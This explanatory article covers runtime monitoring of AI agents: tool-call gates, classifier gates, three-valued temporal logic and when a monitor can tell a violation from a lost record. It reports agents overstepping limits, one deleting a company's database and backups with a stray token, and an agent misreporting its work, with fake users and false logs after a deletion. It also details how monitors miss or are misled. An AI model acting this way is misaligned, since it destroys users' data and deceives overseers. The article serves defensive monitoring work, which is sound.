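# Runtime monitoring of AI agents: telling an unsafe agent from a faulty monitor

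## What does a runtime monitor of an AI agent do, and how can it be wrong?

A runtime monitor is a software component that observes a running system, checks what it observes against a rule, and reports the result or acts on it. Engineers have long used such components, including the watchdog timer that resets a frozen computer. The research field that studies them, runtime verification, took its name from a workshop in 2001. A monitor examines one run at a time, so it cannot show that a program will never misbehave, which a mathematical proof might do. But it works on the actual system rather than a model of it, and it can sometimes intervene before damage happens.

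Developers now put monitors around AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a request to use a tool, such as running a command or querying a database. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next request. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. If an agent with login keys guesses wrong, it can change things outside the conversation, whereas a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence.

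PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database (the live one that customers depend on) and its backups on April 24, 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them with a single call to the cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had run into a credential mismatch, then found an access token stored elsewhere and used it. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that no one was asked to confirm any step.

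A simplified version of that case will serve as a running example. An agent manages a company's databases. It may read, copy and reorganise them, but it may delete production data only after a person has approved that deletion. People record their approvals in a ticket system that the agent cannot write to, and a monitor checks each deletion against those records. If the monitor raises an alarm, the agent may have tried to delete something that nobody had approved, or somebody may have approved the deletion but the record never reached the monitor.

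### One tool call, step by step

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a monitoring system for agents that separates the stages between an agent's request, such as a request to delete a database named "orders", and the monitor's reaction.

An adapter, a piece of code added to the agent's software, turns the request into an event with an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and some data. The sequence of events in one run is called the trace. The approval in the ticket system also becomes an event, but only if someone has installed an adapter there.

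Next, the system simplifies the event. A function that Ferrando calls projection (π) selects the fields the monitor is allowed to see, and a second function, abstraction (α), translates them into the terms of the rule. A long request with parameters and commentary becomes *delete(orders)*. Either function may also discard an event entirely, which can cause errors. If a rule requires an approval within the last six steps, the monitor counts only the steps that remain after filtering, so discarding diagnostic events makes an old approval look more recent than it is.

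The monitor then evaluates its rule. In a notation close to Ferrando's, the rule of the example reads

*delete(d) ⇒ O approved(d)*

where *O* means "now or at some earlier step". To check this the monitor keeps a state *q*. On each input σ it moves to a new state *q′ = δ(q, σ)* and returns a verdict *λ(q′)*. Here the state needs only two facts about each database: whether an approval has arrived, and whether the current event is a request to delete it. The verdict is "violated" exactly when there is a request and no approval. In general a verdict can be satisfied, violated, inconclusive (the monitor works, but the trace does not yet decide the matter, a case to which three-valued logic gives an exact meaning) or error.

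In the last step, the reaction, a decision manager combines the verdicts of all the monitors and picks a response that the adapter can carry out, such as allowing the call, blocking it or passing it to a person. The adapter then carries out that response and records the outcome as another event.

When interpreting an alarm, it matters that this design accepts only the ticket record, not the agent's own claim, as evidence that a deletion has approval. Ng and colleagues give a reason for such strictness by describing a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a database during a code freeze and then generated 4,000 fake users and false logs.

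An attempt also differs from an effect. If the agent requests an unapproved deletion and the monitor blocks it, the database is intact, but the attempt stays in the trace. A monitor whose rule is "no unapproved deletion may ever be requested" will then return "violated" for the rest of the run. If every violation leads to a block, it will also stop a later deletion that a person has properly approved. Ferrando points out that this verdict is no evidence against the later request. The monitor is working as designed, and its alarm concerns the earlier request.

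### Monitors that record and monitors that hold

Many monitors only observe the agent. The one in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tracks signals from each of the agent's steps (its text, the confidence of its tokens, the tools it called, what they returned, how long everything took) and tries to raise an alarm before the task fails. The monitors in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) also offer the agent tools for recovery when they detect a broken contract, but they don't restrict what it does.

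A monitor that only records is too late to stop a deletion. Even if one at PocketOS had produced an accurate alarm, nobody would have read it within the nine seconds the deletion took. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists deleting or overwriting data among the irreversible actions, which have a greater need for reliable real-time controls.

The alternative is a gate, a point where the system holds an action until the monitor returns a verdict. In the example, the gate keeps the delete call from reaching the cloud provider while the monitor checks for the approval. A gate can be very simple. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python predicates that check a tool call's arguments and the state of a database. Ferrando notes that an adapter may report a request as "before execution" and still be passive, in which case the system does not wait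 for the verdict and there is no gate.

Ferrando also proves under what conditions a gate prevents harm. Every effect must pass through the gate, which must check requests one at a time against what has actually happened so far and reject every unsafe one. A rejection or a failure of the monitor must block the action. A stray access token that lets the agent call the cloud provider without going through the gate removes the guarantee, however good the monitor is.

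The most widely documented gate of this kind is itself a language model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14, 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions, but not reading files or editing inside the project folder. It receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to enter there. As a result, if the agent names a job to cancel, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got the name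 from a query or made it up.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Fifty-two is a small sample, and the company was testing its own product. Still, 17% is high enough that the classifier allowing an action doesn't prove the agent behaved well.

Replacing the classifier with a person does not obviously help. In a later study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. The result matters for the running example because an approval record shows only that somebody clicked "approve", not that they read what they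 were approving.

A monitor's mistakes do more harm when it has more authority. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes promoting a detector in a production system from "shadow" observation to a mode in which its verdicts change quality scores and page a person. A false alarm in shadow mode is only logged, but one from a monitor that can block actions stops legitimate work, and repeated false alarms can stop the agent if they end the session. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. When it runs without a user interface, Anthropic terminates the process instead.

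### One alarm, two explanations

Here, an agent is safe if it follows the rule in this run, and a monitor is sound if it receives the evidence it needs and judges that evidence correctly. This gives four combinations of a safe or unsafe agent with a sound or faulty monitor.

| Agent | Monitor | What happens in the example | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Sound | A person approves the deletion, the record arrives, the gate lets the call through | Silence |
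| Unsafe | Sound | Nobody has approved; the gate blocks the call | Alarm |
| Safe | Faulty | A person approves, the record gets lost, the gate blocks the call | Alarm |
| Unsafe | Faulty | Nobody has approved; the monitor died an hour ago and the gate lets calls through | Silence |

The operator has only the last column to go on, and it contains each answer twice.

The table slightly understates the problem, because a faulty monitor can also be right by luck. A monitor that has lost every approval record will block all deletions, including those that nobody approved. One that has stopped running raises no alarms, which is correct for as long as the agent does nothing wrong. So an alarm rules out only a safe agent with a sound monitor, and the absence of an alarm rules out only an unsafe agent with a sound monitor.

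*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the standard source for the vocabulary of faults. It describes the same two ways a detector can fail: it can signal a loss that has not occurred, or fail to signal one that has.

Ferrando produced both failures on purpose. The rule was much like the one in the example: an agent may send a report about an incident only after somebody has approved it for that incident. The approvals happened in LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, and the reports went out through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Of the eight requests to send a report, six were unsafe and two were safe. When the monitor received events from both places, it made no mistakes. When it received only the MCP events, it had no record of any approval and blocked both safe reports.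 When Ferrando kept all the events but erased the incident identifiers, the monitor treated an approval for one incident as approval for another and allowed an unsafe report.

The rule was the same all three times, and only the monitor's evidence changed. We can't tell from eight scripted requests how often this happens in practice, but they show that it can happen easily.

### Names for the faults

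Avižienis and colleagues use "fault" for the cause of a problem and "failure" for the incorrect service that may eventually result. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before it leads to a failure. With monitors, it helps to ask first where the fault is.

In a *sensor fault*, the monitor's observations are missing, late, stale or wrong. Examples are a lost approval record and a record that still shows an approval after the person has withdrawn it. In a *logic fault*, the monitor receives correct observations but judges or forwards them wrongly. For example, it might accept an approval to delete a test copy of "orders" as approval to delete the production database.

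Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were of this second kind. The classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but treated something the user had said as consent, although it did not cover the action. The fault can also occur after the judgement. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reproduces a case in which a detector found forbidden text but the software never passed the result to the step that decides whether to block.

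A *monitor error* is different in that no judgement arrives. For example, the monitor looks up the ticket, but the ticket system does not answer and the request times out. Somebody can at least notice this. A *silent fault* produces no alarm, so the monitor seems to report that all is well, like the dead monitor in the table. The term describes a symptom, not where the fault occurs, so it overlaps with the other terms. Ferrando's missing incident identifiers, for example, were both a sensor fault and a silent fault.

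A *spurious stop* is a stop triggered when the agent was doing nothing unsafe, for instance when the lost record leads the monitor to halt an agent that had approval. A *safe state* is a condition in which one can leave the agent, and whatever it was changing, without further harm. In the example, the agent is in a safe state before the deletion starts. It may not be in one if it has moved half of the customer records to a new database and the booking system is still writing to the old one.

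### Why agents are harder to monitor than ordinary software

With conventional software, engineers can often list the operations that matter and put a check on each. This is harder with an agent, because it chooses its actions at run time and can do the same thing in many ways. To delete a database, it can call the cloud provider's API, type a shell command, or write and run a script that assembles the command. Anthropic therefore instructs its classifier to judge what a chain of commands would actually do, regardless of how the commands are written. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) attributes the difficulty to agents working without a script in a changing environment, where tests before release can cover only a sample of the situations they will meet.

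The evidence is also scattered. In the example, the approval is in the ticket system, the request appears in the agent's framework, and the effect occurs at the cloud provider. Someone has to connect these layers and keep the identifiers that link them. An agent adds another layer when it delegates part of its task to a subagent. Anthropic observes that the subagent sees the delegating agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the moment of delegation, when it can still distinguish the agent's own idea from the user's request.

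The monitor may be a language model too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports on a production system whose 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks kept passing during most of its silent failures. Its developers added a model that criticised the previous day's outputs. It found real problems, including a fabrication, and two bugs in itself. One was a wrong file path. The other was a flaw in how it sampled the outputs. Because of this flaw, it wrongly reported that a text had been cut off, and anyone acting on that report would have looked for the fault in the agent.

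## What does an inconclusive verdict mean in three-valued monitoring logic?

Recognising a faulty monitor requires knowing what a sound monitor would return on the same trace. In three-valued monitoring logic, a sound monitor often returns "inconclusive", which means that the trace so far doesn't settle whether the agent satisfies or violates the rule. For example, an agent that has copied two databases and deleted nothing hasn't broken a rule about deletions, but it could still break it later. An inconclusive verdict is still a result computed from the trace, which a crashed monitor doesn't produce.

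### Rules about the order of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, is a language for rules about what happens when. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, the trace of a run that never ends. Besides "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), the rules below need only three operators:

- *G p* ("always p"): *p* holds now and at every later step.
- *F p* ("eventually p"): *p* holds now or at some later step.
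- *p U q* ("p until q"): *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that.

Take a single database and three kinds of event: *approve*, *delete*, and *other* for everything harmless, such as reading or copying. "No deletion before approval" then becomes

*φ = (¬delete U approve) ∨ G ¬delete*

Either no deletion happens until an approval arrives, or no deletion ever happens. The second condition is needed because *until* alone requires that an approval eventually arrives, and nobody is obliged to approve a deletion.

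A real monitor never has an infinite trace. It has a prefix, the events so far. One could judge the prefix as though the run had ended there, but then "never delete" would count as true until the first deletion and "someone eventually approves" as false until the first approval, and the next event could overturn either verdict. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that two values are misleading for this reason: an operator also needs to know whether a rule really is settled or whether a violation may still occur. Their three-valued version, LTL3, keeps the formulas of LTL and defines the verdict on a prefix *u* as follows:

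- true (⊤) if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies the formula,
- false (⊥) if every infinite continuation of *u* violates it,
- inconclusive (?) otherwise.

A runtime monitor reports true ("satisfied") after a *good prefix*, a sequence of events after which the property holds whatever happens next. It reports false ("violated") after a *bad prefix*, a sequence after which the property is violated whatever happens next. Both verdicts are therefore permanent, as Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*. Bauer and colleagues credit the concepts of good and bad prefixes to Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi.

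"Every continuation" means every sequence of events one could write down, however unlikely. In the standard setting that Bollig describes, the monitor has no model of the system it observes, so it returns "inconclusive" both for an agent that has no access to any delete command and for one that has just announced a plan to wipe the disk. The verdict means that obedience and violation are both still logically possible. It is not a probability or a midpoint between the two.

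### From a formula to a machine

A monitor can't check infinitely many continuations, each infinitely long. Bauer and colleagues found a way to reason about them before the agent starts, which leaves a small machine that only has to look up its next state. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) sets out the steps.

The construction begins with two Büchi automata, one that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula and one that accepts exactly the traces that violate it. A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states and moves between them as it reads an infinite trace event by event. It accepts the trace if it can pass through marked states infinitely often.

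For the deletion rule, the satisfying automaton has two states, *waiting* and *approved*, both marked. From *waiting*, an approval leads to *approved*, a harmless event leads back to *waiting*, and a deletion has no transition, so the automaton gets stuck. From *approved*, every event leads back to *approved*. The violating automaton also has two states, *waiting*, which is unmarked, and *deleted*, which is marked. From *waiting*, a deletion leads to *deleted*, where the automaton stays permanently, and an approval has no transition.

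The next step is an emptiness check, which determines for each state whether the automaton would accept any infinite trace if it started there. If it wouldn't, the state is a dead end, even though the automaton can keep reading events in it. All four states in the example pass, but more complicated rules can produce dead ends. Suppose the company adds that somebody must eventually delete the database, and that nobody may approve anything after a freeze. If the freeze comes before any approval, the agent can no longer comply, because deleting would break one part of the rule and not deleting would break another. The monitor returns "violated" at the freeze, before anything has happened to the database. In general, an LTL3 monitor returns "true" or "false" at the earliest event that justifies it.

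The states that pass become the accepting states of two automata that read finite traces. If the satisfying automaton can be in an accepting state after reading the prefix *u*, some continuation of *u* satisfies the rule, so the verdict is not "false". If the violating automaton can be in an accepting state after reading *u*, some continuation violates the rule, so the verdict is not "true".

An automaton may have several possible moves for the same event, and a monitor would have to follow all of them. Determinisation removes this choice by building a new automaton whose states are sets of the old states, so that each event leads to exactly one set. The empty set means that the old automaton has no possible move left.

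The final step is to run both automata side by side and treat each pair of their states as one state of a new machine, the product. If the satisfying automaton is outside its accepting states, the machine outputs "violated". If the violating automaton is outside its accepting states, it outputs "satisfied". If both are still in accepting states, it outputs "inconclusive". For the deletion rule, only three pairs can occur:

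| Current state | Next state after *other* | After *approve* | After *delete* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Approved | Deleted | Inconclusive |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved | Satisfied |
| Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Violated |

Bauer and colleagues proved that the machine's output agrees with the definition of LTL3 on every finite trace. These are its verdicts on three short traces:

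| Events | Verdict after each event |
|---|---|
| copy, approve, delete | inconclusive, satisfied, satisfied |
| copy, delete, approve | inconclusive, violated, violated |
| copy, read, copy | inconclusive, inconclusive, inconclusive |

An approval after the deletion doesn't undo the violation. If the approval comes first, the rule is permanently satisfied, so the agent could delete the database again without new approval after someone has restored it, which the company may not want. If every deletion needs a fresh approval, the monitor can never return "satisfied", because a later deletion without approval is always possible.

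Bauer and colleagues use a shorter formula of the same shape, *¬p U init*, for the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialisation function. The corresponding formula here would be *¬delete U approve*, without the second half. This rule is stricter, because it rules out an infinite run in which nobody ever approves or deletes anything. Its monitor is still the same three-state machine, because the two rules disagree only about such runs, and no finite prefix is enough to establish that an approval or deletion will never come.

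In the worst case, the size of the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. But when Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a collection of specifications that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues had published in 1999, almost all of them had fewer than 100 states and transitions. Programs such as *LTL3 Tools* generate the monitor from the formula automatically.

### Rules that never get a verdict

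A monitor that has returned "inconclusive" a thousand times may still return "true" or "false" later. Bollig calls a rule *monitorable* if every prefix has some finite extension on which the monitor returns one of those two verdicts. The literature calls a prefix with no such extension *ugly*. After an ugly prefix, the monitor will always return "inconclusive", so one might as well switch it off.

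Safety properties are always monitorable. A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so the violation becomes certain at a specific event. "Never delete production data" is an example. Such a rule is monitorable because, for any prefix, either all continuations satisfy the rule and the prefix is already good, or some continuation violates the rule and turns bad after finitely many events. The same argument, with good and bad swapped, applies to co-safety properties, where every trace that satisfies the rule has a good prefix, as with "someone eventually approves". Some monitorable rules belong to neither class, such as Bollig's example *F p ∨ G r*, "p happens eventually, or r holds for ever".

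If a rule is monitorable, a conclusive verdict is possible but not guaranteed. Under a rule such as "never delete production data", the monitor can return only "violated" or "inconclusive", so an agent that complies gets "inconclusive" after every event for as long as it runs.

Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah (2019), in *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock*, use a weaker sense of "monitorable", in which at least one trace must lead to a verdict. Consider the rule that an agent must either write a log entry in its second step or write log entries infinitely often. A log entry in the second step satisfies the rule, but without one, no later event can settle whether the agent has complied. The rule is monitorable by this definition but not by Bollig's, and a monitor for it may become useless after two events.

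A much more ordinary rule is useless from the start:

*G (request → F answer)*

The verdict on the rule "every request eventually gets an answer" is always "inconclusive", because any finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that violates it. The whole trace satisfies the rule if an answer comes next and nobody makes another request, and violates it if a new request comes next and is never answered. Even if a request for approval has gone unanswered for a year, the verdict is still "inconclusive", because the answer might come tomorrow.

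Adding a deadline solves this problem. Timed versions of the logic attach a time interval to the operators, so one can write "every request gets an answer within ten minutes". If a request goes unanswered for more than ten minutes, no later event can undo the violation, so the prefix is bad. The rule is now a safety property, and the monitor can return "violated". It can never return "satisfied", because another request may always follow.

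In Bollig's timed logic, the repair also requires a clock that produces its own events. Events carry timestamps, and the monitor evaluates formulas only when an event occurs. Without the clock, if nothing happens after the request, the monitor cannot detect that the deadline has passed.

If an agent's sessions end, the specification can also treat the end of a session as an event and require an answer before it: *G (request → (¬end U answer))*. A session that ends with a request outstanding then has a bad prefix. But the monitor reaches that verdict only when the session ends, so it may be useful for an audit but comes too late for a gate.

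Rules without a deadline are common. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) reports a count by Bauer and colleagues in which 43 of 97 formulas from the specification pattern collection get the verdict "inconclusive" on every finite trace. The collection is much older than AI agents, so the share could be quite different among rules for agents. Still, it is easy to leave out the deadline when writing a rule for an agent, as in "the agent must report every incident".

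### Verdicts without certainty

One response is to divide the inconclusive cases. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart later proposed a four-valued logic called RV-LTL (Runtime Verification Linear Temporal Logic). It keeps "true" and "false" where LTL3 returns them. Where LTL3 returns "inconclusive", RV-LTL evaluates the formula as though the run had ended at that point, and the verdict becomes "presumably true" or "presumably false". For the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, the result is:

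| Event | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| copy | inconclusive | presumably true |
| request | inconclusive | presumably false |
| copy | inconclusive | presumably false |
| answer | inconclusive | presumably true |
| request | inconclusive | presumably false |

This is more useful to an operator because "presumably false" now means that a request is outstanding. It also distinguishes the two deletion rules that share an LTL3 monitor. In an uneventful run, "no deletion before approval" is presumably true, while the version that requires an eventual approval is presumably false.

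But a verdict of "presumably true" guarantees little. Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider object that RV-LTL can return it for every prefix of a run that violates the rule. Suppose an agent must eventually settle permanently on either the main server or the backup, but it keeps alternating between them forever. At every point, the agent's last step is on one of the servers, so a run that ended there would count as settled. RV-LTL therefore returns "presumably true" each time, even though the infinite run breaks the rule.

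Fischer uses a statistical monitor that always returns true or false, along with a measure of confidence. The method assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. The monitor has only the states visited so far and a lower bound, *p*min, on the probability of any possible move.

The monitor builds the chain that makes the observed trace most likely. This chain contains only the states and moves observed so far, and each move's probability is its share of the observed departures from the state where it starts. Fischer proves that in this chain, the probability that the run will satisfy the formula is always 0 or 1. The monitor returns "false" for 0 and "true" for 1. To measure confidence in the verdict, it compares the likelihood of the trace under this chain with the highest likelihood under any chain that would give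 the opposite verdict.

Suppose an agent has sent a request and entered a state called *retry*, which it has since repeated *n* times. In the best-fitting chain, *retry* leads only to *retry*, so no answer ever comes and the verdict is "false". In any rival chain where the answer does come, there must be a way out of *retry* with a probability of at least *p*min. Each repetition then has a probability of at most 1 − *p*min, and the trace is at least

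*(1 / (1 − p*min*))ⁿ*

times as likely under the best-fitting chain. If *p*min is 0.1, this ratio is about 8 after 20 repetitions and about 194 after 50.

Fischer compares the ratio to betting odds and deliberately doesn't offer it as a probability that the rule holds. Such a probability would exist only if somebody had drawn the system at random from a known collection, but engineers design these systems. The method guarantees that, with probability one, the verdict eventually becomes correct and the confidence then grows without limit. Until then the verdict may change, and the output doesn't show when it has become correct.

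The assumptions are hard to meet for an AI agent. A language model's next action can depend on the whole conversation so far, so the state would have to include the conversation, and the agent would rarely visit the same state twice. The lower bound on the probabilities would be a guess. The confidence also depends entirely on the trace. If a broken adapter keeps sending *retry* after the agent has stopped retrying, the confidence that the agent is stuck rises with every false event.

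### Inconclusive is not an error

LTL3 defines a verdict by a formula, a finite trace and the possible continuations of that trace, regardless of the monitor's condition. Every finite trace has exactly one of three values, including "inconclusive", so a working monitor always has a verdict to return. After a monitor error, the trace still has its value, but the monitor has failed to compute it. LTL3 has no value for this failure, so the surrounding software needs a separate one.

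| Value | What it establishes about the trace so far | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Every continuation obeys the rule | Nothing |
| Violated | Every continuation breaks the rule | Nothing |
| Inconclusive | Some continuations obey the rule and some break it | Further events |
| Error | Nothing | Repairing the monitor or running it again |

An "inconclusive" verdict provides information that an error does not. Suppose a gate adds the agent's request to the trace before it lets the action through. If the monitor for the deletion rule then returns "inconclusive", the request has not broken the rule, because an unapproved deletion would have made the prefix bad. If the monitor returns an error, the request may be an unapproved deletion that a working monitor would have caught.

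Suppose a developer merges "error" into "inconclusive", perhaps because the programming interface allows only three values. The agent requests a deletion that nobody has approved, the monitor's lookup times out, and the software returns "inconclusive". If the gate allows inconclusive actions, the agent deletes the database. If the gate blocks them, the agent can't copy a database before someone has approved a deletion, because that step is inconclusive too. A developer can't choose a good response to errors while they share a value with ordinary work, and the choice is difficult even when they don't.

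Errors can also affect later verdicts. The three-state machine stores only its current state, not the trace. If it crashes after an approval and restarts in *waiting*, it will return "violated" for the approved deletion that follows. Its verdicts are unreliable until someone replays the earlier events or restores the state.

A recent algorithm for monitoring business agents does not distinguish an inconclusive verdict from a failed evaluation. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a monitor that appends each observed event to the trace and then evaluates each safety rule. If the verdict is "violated", the monitor intervenes by pausing the agent, undoing its action or passing the case on. If the verdict is "inconclusive", the monitor adds one to a watchdog counter for that rule. The algorithm has no branch for an evaluation that fails,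 and it specifies no count at which the watchdog acts.

One of Tuan and Sanyal's example rules comes from banking and requires the agent to eventually file a report on any transaction over $10,000. This rule has the form *G (request → F answer)*, so it never gets a conclusive verdict. If one agent files every report promptly and another never files any, the watchdog counter reads 1,000 for both after 1,000 events. It also reads 1,000 if every evaluation has timed out and the software has recorded each timeout as "inconclusive". A threshold on this counter would stop the agent that files its reports at the same moment as the one that doesn't.

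The counter advances only after the monitor has observed an event and evaluated the rule, so it stops advancing if the connection fails and events no longer arrive. A traditional watchdog timer counts time instead, and it acts when the regular signals from the system stop.

Two changes would help a good deal. The first is a deadline of, say, fifteen days, with a clock to enforce it, so that the monitor could return "violated" for a missing report. The second is a separate count of errors and missing events, which would then concern only the monitor. However, Tuan and Sanyal's work is mainly about testing agents before deployment, and their experiments evaluate how test scenarios are generated, not this monitor. The weakness is in a design on paper, and nobody has reported a failure from it.

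A separate error value covers only failures that are detected. Tuan and Sanyal rely on an append-only, tamper-evident store of the agent's actions, which they say gives the monitor a complete and trustworthy record. Such a store prevents people from altering events after they arrive, but it can't ensure that every event arrives. The theory makes a similar assumption. Bollig's classical setting has an observer who sees everything, and Dorosty and colleagues assume that no message between their monitors is lost or corrupted. A monitor that misses the approval in *copy, approve, delete* correctly computes "violated" for *copy, delete* and has no error to report.

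## When can a monitor tell a violation from a fault in what it observes?

When an approval record gets lost, the verdict "violated" is correct for the trace the monitor received, but wrong about the agent. If another run with nothing lost could have delivered exactly the same events, no monitor can tell from those events which of the two runs took place. Otherwise, the monitor has enough information to detect the loss.

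### Runs that look the same

Bollig models an event as a set of facts that hold at one step, such as "a person approves", "the agent requests a deletion" or "a record gets lost". The monitor is an observer who receives only certain kinds of fact. *obs(u)* is what remains of a trace *u* after removing everything the observer can't receive. Two traces *u* and *u′* look the same to the observer if *obs(u) = obs(u′)*.

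Here, a monitor "knows" a statement if the statement is true in every possible run that would have looked the same to the monitor so far. A monitor that has received an approval record knows that somebody approved, provided that false records are impossible. If records can go missing, a monitor that hasn't received one doesn't know that nobody approved.

The standard account of when an observer can detect a hidden fault goes back to Sampath and colleagues in 1995. A fault *e* is *diagnosable* within *D* steps if, once it has happened, every run that still looks the same *D* steps later contains the fault too. In Bollig's notation:

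*G (e → Xᴰ K P e)*

*G* means "always", as before. *Xᴰ* means "*D* steps later", *K* means "the observer knows", and *P* means "now or at some earlier step". The whole formula means that whenever the fault happens, the observer knows *D* steps later that it has happened. The observer doesn't need to know at which step the fault happened.

Two runs are enough to show that a monitor cannot always detect a fault within *D* steps. One has a fault at some step *k*, the other has no fault up to step *k + D*, and both produce the same observations up to then. A computer can search for such a pair by running two copies of the system side by side. It forces both copies to produce the same observations, keeps one free of faults, and counts up to *D* steps after the fault in the other. For a system with *n* states, the search needs about *n² × (D + 2)* combined states, so it takes polynomial time in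 *n* and *D*. This is little computation by the standards of the field. For arbitrary formulas about time and knowledge, the computation needed grows faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials.

Bollig also proves that a reliable alarm exists if and only if the fault is diagnosable within *D* steps. A reliable alarm is one that is on from *D* steps after any fault and stays off as long as no fault has happened. If the search finds a pair of runs, the alarm would have to be both on and off for the same observations. Replacing a simple rule checker with a large language model that gets the same inputs wouldn't change this.

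An operator may care more about confirming that the monitor's inputs have been sound than about detecting faults. Bollig shows that the two guarantees are equivalent for a single observer. The observer can detect every fault within *D* steps exactly when, at every point after the first *D* steps of a fault-free run, it can rule out any fault that occurred *D* or more steps earlier.

The proof first assumes that every fault becomes known within *D* steps. A run without faults then can't look the same as a run that had a fault at least *D* steps ago, because the observer would already know of that fault, which means that every run that looks the same contains one. So in a run without faults, the observer can certify that no fault had happened *D* steps ago. For the other direction, the proof assumes that the observer can always certify this in a run without faults. If such a run still looked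 the same as a faulty run *D* steps after the fault, the observer would also certify this in the faulty run, where it is false. So every fault becomes known within *D* steps.

The certificate is always *D* steps old. If *D* is ten, a monitor that has to judge a deletion now can at best confirm that its inputs were sound ten steps ago, and confirmation of its current inputs may come too late.

### Four ways for a sensor fault to show

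Bollig illustrates the definitions with four small systems, which apply to this question if we read the error in them as a sensor fault. The monitor can receive two kinds of message, *ordinary* and *reset*. In a run without a fault, it receives an ordinary message at every step.

| System | What the monitor receives in a run with a sensor fault | Is the fault diagnosable? |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | An ordinary message at the fault and one more after it, then only resets | Yes, within 2 steps |
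| S₂ | Ordinary messages for ever | No |
| S₃ | Nothing at the step of the fault, then ordinary messages for ever | Yes, immediately |
| S₄ | Ordinary messages for an unlimited but finite time, then only resets | Eventually, but not within any fixed number of steps |

S₂ is the dangerous one in practice. An adapter that loses its connection and keeps sending its last stored value behaves like this, because its output gives no sign that anything has changed.

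In S₃ the monitor detects the fault only because it expects a message at every step, so a missing message leaves a blank. Bollig also describes a setting in which the observer receives nothing at an empty step and can't count that step. There is then no blank, and the monitor can do no better in S₃ than in S₂. A lost approval also leaves no blank, because people grant approvals at irregular times and the monitor can't expect one at any particular step.

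In S₄ the resets always come eventually, but there is no fixed limit on how long the ordinary messages may continue first. An auditor who reads the logs afterwards can use such a signal, but a gate that must decide about a deletion within seconds can't rely on it.

All of these answers depend on a list of possible runs. Ordinary runtime verification has no such list and allows any event to follow any other. No hidden fault is then diagnosable, because for every run with the fault there is an otherwise identical run without it. A monitor can therefore recognise a sensor fault only under assumptions about what healthy inputs look like. These can be assumptions about the adapters and the ticket system, since engineers can decide what a ticket system sends. They need not cover what the language model will do next, which nobody can model reliably.

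### A lost approval, with and without numbers

In the running example, suppose that approval records can go missing and that the monitor expects nothing at fixed times. These two runs are then possible:

| What happens | What the monitor receives |
|---|---|
| The agent copies "orders" and deletes it without approval | copy, delete |
| The agent copies "orders", a person approves the deletion, the record gets lost, the agent deletes | copy, delete |

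The agent broke the rule in one run, and the monitor had a sensor fault in the other. If both runs continue in the same way, their observations will always be identical, so neither the lost record nor the violation is diagnosable for any *D*. The monitor could return "unapproved, or a record is missing", which would be more accurate than "violated", but it couldn't determine which was true. It would need more information to separate the two cases, because better logic can't distinguish identical observations.

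Numbering each record is an easy way to give the monitor more information. Suppose the ticket system numbers its approvals in order. Approval 41 allows the deletion of "sessions", and a later approval allows the deletion of "logs".

| What happens | What the monitor receives |
|---|---|
| Nobody approves "orders" | 41 sessions, 42 logs, delete(orders) |
| Somebody approves "orders" as number 42, and the record gets lost | 41 sessions, 43 logs, delete(orders) |

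Now the observations differ. If numbers go missing only when records do, then 41 followed by 42 means no record is missing between them, and a jump from 41 to 43 means record 42 is missing.

But the monitor can detect the gap only when number 43 arrives. If the agent requests the deletion just after number 42 is lost, the monitor's last record is 41 and it has no sign that one is missing. The next approval may come in a minute or next month, which makes this a case like S₄. To limit the delay, the ticket system has to send something at regular intervals, or the gate has to query it for the latest number before deciding.

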